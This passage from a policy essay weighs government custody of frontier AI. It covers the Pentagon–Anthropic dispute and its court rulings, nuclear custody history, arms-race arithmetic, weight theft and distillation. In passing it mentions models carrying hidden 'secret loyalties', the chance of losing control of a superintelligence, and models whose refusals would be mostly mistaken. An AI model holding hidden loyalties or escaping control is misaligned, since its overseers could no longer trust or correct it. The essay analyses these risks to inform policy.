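Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2019) found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. The count includes traffic management and ordinary policing, so it doesn't measure abuse, and wealthier countries can afford more of these tools. There is much less evidence on whether having them makes a democratic government more repressive, and the Chinese results may not carry over to a country with a free press and contested elections.

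Language models could extend this kind of control from recognizing faces to monitoring conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with proposals to monitor social media. Such a ban only inconveniences users who can download a capable Chinese model instead.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The United States had its own dispute over surveillance in 2026. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department wanted to bring Claude to its internal platform, GenAI.mil, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, and the department asked Anthropic to replace those terms with permission for "all lawful uses". Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was then the only large language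 model authorized on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Anthropic was willing to loosen its terms but kept two prohibitions, on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human in the decision. Amodei told CBS News that this left about 98% to 99% of potential uses open, according to PPC Land. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, he stressed that the company wanted to help defend democracies and that the military was already using Claude for intelligence analysis.

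Amodei has separately applied Arendt's point to autonomous drones, saying that constitutional protections in the military depend on people who would disobey illegal orders. The surveillance prohibition is instead based on the fact that much surveillance is legal. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence acknowledged in a report released in 2023 that American intelligence agencies buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers. An "all lawful uses" clause might let an agency use AI to combine these records into a profile of every American.

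#### Who should decide?

The government's best argument is that voters elect a president to command the military, while nobody elected Anthropic. If Congress has allowed a use, a supplier's chief executive shouldn't be able to forbid it, just as an aircraft maker can't choose which targets to bomb. Wars also produce situations that a contract's drafters didn't foresee, and a commander can't stop to negotiate.

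The Pentagon also worried that Claude might stop working when needed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to change the model's weights and guardrails. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Media reports linked these questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding and said it had no remote switch or back door.

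These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier. They don't show that it planned either of the forbidden uses, since a customer may object to a restriction it never intends to break. But a supplier's right to refuse means little if the government can ruin the supplier for using it.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day, Hegseth publicly ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department then canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. The department allowed up to 180 days for the removal, and Anthropic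 pointed out that this meant demanding up to six more months of service from a company it called a security risk.

#### Two laws and two answers

The department had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her. If the department was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Her order let the department switch to other suppliers (Lin, 2026). On 27 August she ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech and that the department had denied it a fair process. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as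 supply chain risk* (2026).

The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. In April the court refused to suspend the designation during a war, comparing the military's needs with a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

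The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product, as the law uses the word, without a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using an old version forever. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, and that a contractor that openly enforces its terms does neither. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking the label.

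The two courts can interpret "risk" differently without contradicting each other, because they were applying different laws. Their free speech rulings are harder to reconcile, since Lin found retaliation and the majority in Washington found none. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because it has reversed several panels that sided with the executive.

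The dispute is better evidence of how a government treats refusal than of how it would use a model. The public learned about the dispute, as it did about the Hugging Face break-in, only because a separate company was free to talk. In a state project, the objector would probably have been an employee whom a supervisor could reassign.

### The school in Minab

The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's deadline. Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

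Press reports citing American officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude played in this one.

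Nothing public shows that anyone meant to hit the school in Minab, so the strike isn't evidence of deliberate misuse. It also doesn't show that an AI system chose the target. But the strike suggests that a human decision at the end of the process may offer limited protection. Officers reviewing 1,000 targets one at a time over the full 24 hours would have had an average of 86 seconds for each, though several teams could have worked at once and some checks may have come earlier.

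By 26 November, nearly nine months later, the Pentagon hadn't released its findings, and the model's supplier didn't know what had happened. If the state also owned the model, even fewer outsiders would be able to ask what happened.

### What courts and legislatures can do

Anthropic had good lawyers, a public order to challenge, and evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A person under secret surveillance has none of these advantages. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit against a federal surveillance program because the plaintiffs, who included lawyers and journalists, couldn't prove that the government was watching them.

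Four months later, Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. A secret court had been approving the program since 2006. In May 2015, nine years after the first approval, an ordinary appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized the program, and Congress ended it the next month. The courts and Congress did eventually work as checks, but only after the leak made the program public.

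Legislatures can act much faster when an abuse is public. In December 2024, South Korea's lawmakers voted to lift martial law within a few hours of its declaration, but they were able to because the soldiers in the building let them hold the vote. An automated force that obeyed only the president could have stopped them.

Congress can also write limits into law before anyone has such a force. The executive branch itself set many of the current limits on military AI. A 2023 Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, and a defense secretary can rewrite it. A president can also replace President Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, without asking Congress. A law against mass domestic surveillance with AI would be harder to remove. It would also settle much of the Pentagon's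 dispute with Anthropic by making one of the two disputed uses unlawful.

### When civilians held the bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of US nuclear weapons to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission rather than to the military, which would be the one to use them. The military could have them only if the president ordered it. In 1948 the military asked for custody, and President Truman refused.

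The design of early bombs helped because the nuclear core was a separate part that a crew inserted before use. The military could practice with the rest of the bomb while the commission kept the core.

Civilian custody began to weaken after about four years. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman transferred nine complete bombs to the Air Force. President Eisenhower transferred many more, because commanders argued that they couldn't wait for civilians to deliver weapons during a surprise attack. By the late 1950s, new bombs had their cores sealed inside, so nobody could divide custody by keeping the parts separate. President Johnson gave the military the remaining finished weapons in 1967, which ended civilian custody after twenty years.

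Control then depended more on locks. In 1962 the government began fitting nuclear weapons in Europe with devices that required a code. These locks still depended on the people who used them. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the Air Force had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it.

An AI custodian would face the same pressure. A military that relied on a model every minute would want a copy on its own machines, and a war would be the worst time for the custodian to refuse. A civilian custodian might find it easier to keep control of training new models, which nobody needs to do within minutes, than of the weights of a model the military already uses.

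The commission also restrained only the generals, since the president could order a transfer at any time. A design meant to stop a head of state from misusing AI would need a custodian whom that leader couldn't overrule alone. The United States has never had such a custodian for nuclear weapons.

Buying from several developers, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, has a similar limit. If one company builds a secret loyalty into its systems, the other suppliers' systems wouldn't share it, which protects the government. But the public gets much less protection from the government itself, which can give the work to whichever supplier scrutinizes it least.

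### Models that refuse unlawful orders

If AI replaces soldiers who might have refused an order, developers could train the AI to refuse too. Soldiers must disobey clearly illegal orders, and a model could follow the same rule. Every copy would apply that rule, so the uniformity that makes an obedient model useful to a ruler would make a law-abiding one harder to misuse.

Even an accurate model would make many mistakes, because most orders are lawful. Suppose it receives a million orders, of which 10 are illegal. It refuses 90% of the illegal ones and mistakenly refuses 0.1% of the rest:

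Correct refusals: 90% × 10 = 9

Mistaken refusals: 0.1% × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

More than 99% of the model's refusals would be wrong, and commanders would soon want to turn the refusal feature off. It might be better for the model to pause and send doubtful orders to a military lawyer outside the chain of command. Reviewing about 1,000 cases in a million is manageable, though some couldn't wait for review.

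A model also has only the information its user gives it. An official could hide an illegal operation from it by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks, or by describing opposition politicians as terrorists. People can be deceived in the same way, but they can also check what they are told against what they see, as a soldier could if he were sent to a parliament.

Whoever holds the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals. A president who wanted this done would have to get a company to do it under private custody, but would need only a few engineers under state custody. The safeguard would therefore be weakest where it is most needed. An outside custodian could make retraining harder to get away with by checking that the model in use was the one it had approved.

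The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds a legal difficulty. If training a model to observe limits can count as manipulating it, even when the developer has good reasons, a supplier that builds in refusals risks losing military work. A model that refused only illegal orders would be easier to defend, since the Pentagon had asked only for lawful uses, but officials would probably dispute which orders are illegal. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that companies risk punishment under the decision for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

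### The danger of leaving it to companies

Supporters of state custody can reply that a company could seize power too, perhaps through the secret loyalties that Cotra describes. Two of the three risk factors in *AI-Enabled Coups* apply to a company leader at least as much as to a president, and citizens can't vote a chief executive out. Although Anthropic turned down the Pentagon, another company, or Anthropic under another chief executive, might agree to anything for a large enough contract.

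This is a strong reply to anyone who wants the companies left alone. But a president already has an army, a police force and the power to arrest people, while a company leader starts with none of these and would have to deceive or defeat a government that has all three. As long as the government remains much stronger than the companies, giving the government frontier models adds power to the party already closest to being able to misuse them.

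That would change if one company got far enough ahead to threaten the state. A government might then have to take control of the company's models to protect itself. Its officials would be safer custodians than the company only if somebody could still refuse them. That safeguard should be arranged before the takeover, while the president still needs money from Congress and cooperation from the engineers.

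## Would state custody slow the race and prevent theft?

Some people accept that a government might misuse frontier models but still want it to hold them. They think a single national project would end the race between American developers and could use its lead over China to take more time on safety. They also expect the project to guard the weights better than a company can.

### Racing at home

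In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A merger would remove this pressure between American companies, but not between countries.

The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can also race each other, and regulation could restrain several companies without a merger, as Forethought points out. Competition can also encourage caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This anecdote comes from an interested party, but a single project would have no rivals to lose recruits to.

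### Turning a lead into time

The race with China would continue, and a country that is far ahead can slow down later without falling behind. Forethought therefore asks how a merger would affect the American lead. Pooling every Western developer's chips could lengthen it, but more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas could shorten it. China might also merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan.

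Some invented numbers show how easily these effects could change the outcome. Suppose American developers would reach AGI nine months before China. They could stop for six months to work on safety and still finish three months ahead:

9 − 6 = 3 months

Now suppose the United States merges its developers, and China responds by merging its own and finishes four months sooner. The lead shrinks to five months, and the same pause loses it by a month:

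9 − 4 − 6 = −1 month

The table adds two more effects, one after the other. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What happens | American lead | After a 6-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| No merger | 9 months | 3 months ahead |
| Both countries merge their developers, and China gains 4 months | 5 months | 1 month behind |
| Pooled chips also save the American project 3 months | 8 months | 2 months ahead |
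| Bureaucracy also costs it 4 months | 4 months | 2 months behind |

Nobody knows the true size of these effects, which is why Forethought rests its case against merging on the concentration of power instead.

Even a project with a long lead might not use it to pause. Forethought notes that if the government had founded the project to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment could be politically harder for the government than for a private company.

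The lead is also short compared with the time safety work might take. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In September, he argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). On either estimate, the United States would probably lose its lead before finishing the safety work.

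### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a national race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They start from two assumptions that supporters of the race already make: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed countries, and that governments know this.

If so, China would have a strong reason to attack American data centres before the project finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or conventional weapons in the hope of avoiding nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

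A project that avoided an attack could still lose control of the AI it built. Its military advantage would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, because otherwise rivals could keep up. That speed would also leave the least time to work out how to control the AI. If the project did keep control, the few people in charge would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country.

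Good security protects the project from theft but could make an attack more likely. If spies can get in, China can keep pace, and the race achieves little. If they can't, China has fewer alternatives to an attack, and concentrating the project in a few guarded places makes it easier to destroy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country scores 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Let p be the chance that the other country holds back. The expected scores are:

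Holding back: 10p

Racing: 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even far from perfect inspections could be good enough. But this depends heavily on the low score for winning alone. If the lone racer scored 9, the other country would have to be more than 50% likely to hold back. If the lone racer scored 12, racing would always be better, and a president who expected to win safely might well score it that high.

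The best reply to the trap comes from another of Katzke and Futerman's examples. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, building is the smaller risk, even for a government that takes the danger seriously. The comparison leaves out the risks of war and of dictatorship at home, but these would have to add more than ten percentage points to the risk of building for holding back to look better.

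Inspections could also change the answer by cutting the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because the data centres needed would be so large, though they concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make it harder.

Their argument is therefore a good reason to prefer a treaty to a race, but a weaker reason to hold back without a treaty. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. State custody might make that strategy easier, provided the government really wanted to go slowly.

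### One vault or five

A single project would have fewer systems for a thief to break into, and the government could give it the best protection available. But it would also be a more valuable target, and Forethought thinks foreign governments might attack it harder and sooner, perhaps before its defences were ready.

To see how these effects compare, suppose five companies each have a 10% chance a year of losing their weights to a spy, and that the risks are independent. These numbers are also invented. The chance that at least one company loses its weights is:

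1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

The leading companies are only a few months apart, so a thief could steal a model nearly as good as the best one from whichever company has the weakest security. If a single project's better security cut the risk of theft to 5%, more determined attackers would have to make theft about eight times as likely to cancel the benefit.

Forethought suggests that the government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies. That would help, but if all five companies each cut their risk of theft to 5%, the chance of at least one theft would still be 23%. Each would have to cut its risk to about 1% to match the single project.

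This is a better argument for merging than Forethought allows, but it counts each developer as a single point of entry. Some of the risk grows with the number of employees and buildings, and a merged project might employ most of the people who now work for the five companies. If all the risk came from employees whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit, and the merger changed only their employer, the risk would stay at 41%.

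Forethought also thinks a merger is more likely to stop less capable thieves from stealing weights than to stop China, which has great resources and would be even more motivated to steal them.

### The spies at Los Alamos

Insiders can compromise even a heavily guarded government project, as the Manhattan Project shows. A secret Army report from December 1945 called it "more drastically guarded than any other highly secret war development" (Batvinis, 2014, *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*). Counterintelligence agents posed as electricians, gamblers and exterminators, and one worked as a hotel clerk for over two years, according to the project's official history, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

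Soviet spies got into Los Alamos anyway. Los Alamos National Laboratory names four who worked there: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the Army machinist David Greenglass and the Army technician Oscar Seborer. Historians did not confirm Seborer's spying until September 2019, according to *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021). *Espionage* (National Museum of Nuclear Science and History, 2014) points out that the spies held positions of trust and worked for the Soviet Union, then an American ally, rather than for Germany or Japan.

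A decoded Soviet cable alerted the authorities to Fuchs, and they questioned him in December 1949, according to Smithsonian Magazine. By then the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb, which closely copied an American design. Historians often estimate that the spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

No private bomb project existed for comparison, so this history can't show that companies would have kept the secret better. It does show that a government can guard a site very well and still unknowingly hire spies to work there. For an AI project, a long delay in discovering a theft might be the worst part, because the project might pause for six months on the strength of a lead it had already lost.

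Stolen model weights would be easier to use than a stolen bomb design, but they are harder to take. After its spies stole bomb designs, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, whereas a thief with stolen weights needs only chips. But a physicist could memorize much of a bomb design, and nobody can memorize a trillion numbers, so a project could make weights much harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the building. An employee could still leave knowing how to train the next model.

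### How long a monopoly would last

Even perfect security wouldn't stop other developers from catching up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far models with downloadable weights lag behind proprietary ones. For each downloadable model, he finds the first day that a publicly available proprietary model reached the same score on an index of AI progress, then counts the days since.

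On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier, up from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the gap at about 4.4 months and cited Epoch AI's estimate of four months.

If the US government had taken over every American frontier model on 3 December, anyone could still have downloaded a model about as good as the best public American one at the start of September. The true gap may be longer than these roughly three months, since companies may reach a given score privately before they release a model. But a government that wanted to keep a dangerous capability to itself for years would need a way to stop foreign developers from reproducing it, such as a treaty or very effective chip controls.

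#### Copying through the front door

Some of those developers train their models on the outputs of stronger American models, a technique called distillation. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. It alleges that they extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, often using intermediaries to get around regional restrictions, and that Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

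*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique. The technique isn't illegal. For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output as China tries to offset tighter chip controls. It is much less clear how much of China's progress depends on this output.

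Guarding the weights does nothing against distillation, because the copier only needs to ask the model questions. A state project that sold access to its models would have the same problem as a company. If it kept its best models off the market, copiers would have nothing new to learn from and would probably fall further behind. A government could restrict releases in this way without owning the developer, but doing so would also deny the models to hospitals, researchers and everyone else.

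Distillation also affects how much of their lead the Americans would lose by pausing. The lead-time example assumes that China keeps moving at its own speed while the Americans stop. If Chinese developers rely heavily on copying new American models, they would slow down too once they had caught up with the last release. The more accurate the agencies' accusations are, the smaller the loss should be.

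### What a delay buys

A private company has already slowed down a little without waiting for its competitors. On 30 November 2026, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

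Anthropic postponed one training run for six weeks. Lifland reports that, according to the AI Futures Project's model, this delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though that is probably a slight underestimate. The effect was small because Anthropic's other research continued. The postponement still gave Anthropic six weeks to work on security before it had a more capable model to protect.

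Restricting how developers use their new models seems to cause a longer delay. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's. Any forecast of this kind is very uncertain.

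A government project could impose such a wait on itself, and a regulator could impose it on every American company. Either would have to control what developers do with models internally, because delaying training runs alone would achieve little. But a 126-day wait is longer than the 93 days that separated the best public American model from Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. If Chinese developers could keep up their pace without new American models to copy, they might catch up during the wait, whether the government or private companies owned the American models.
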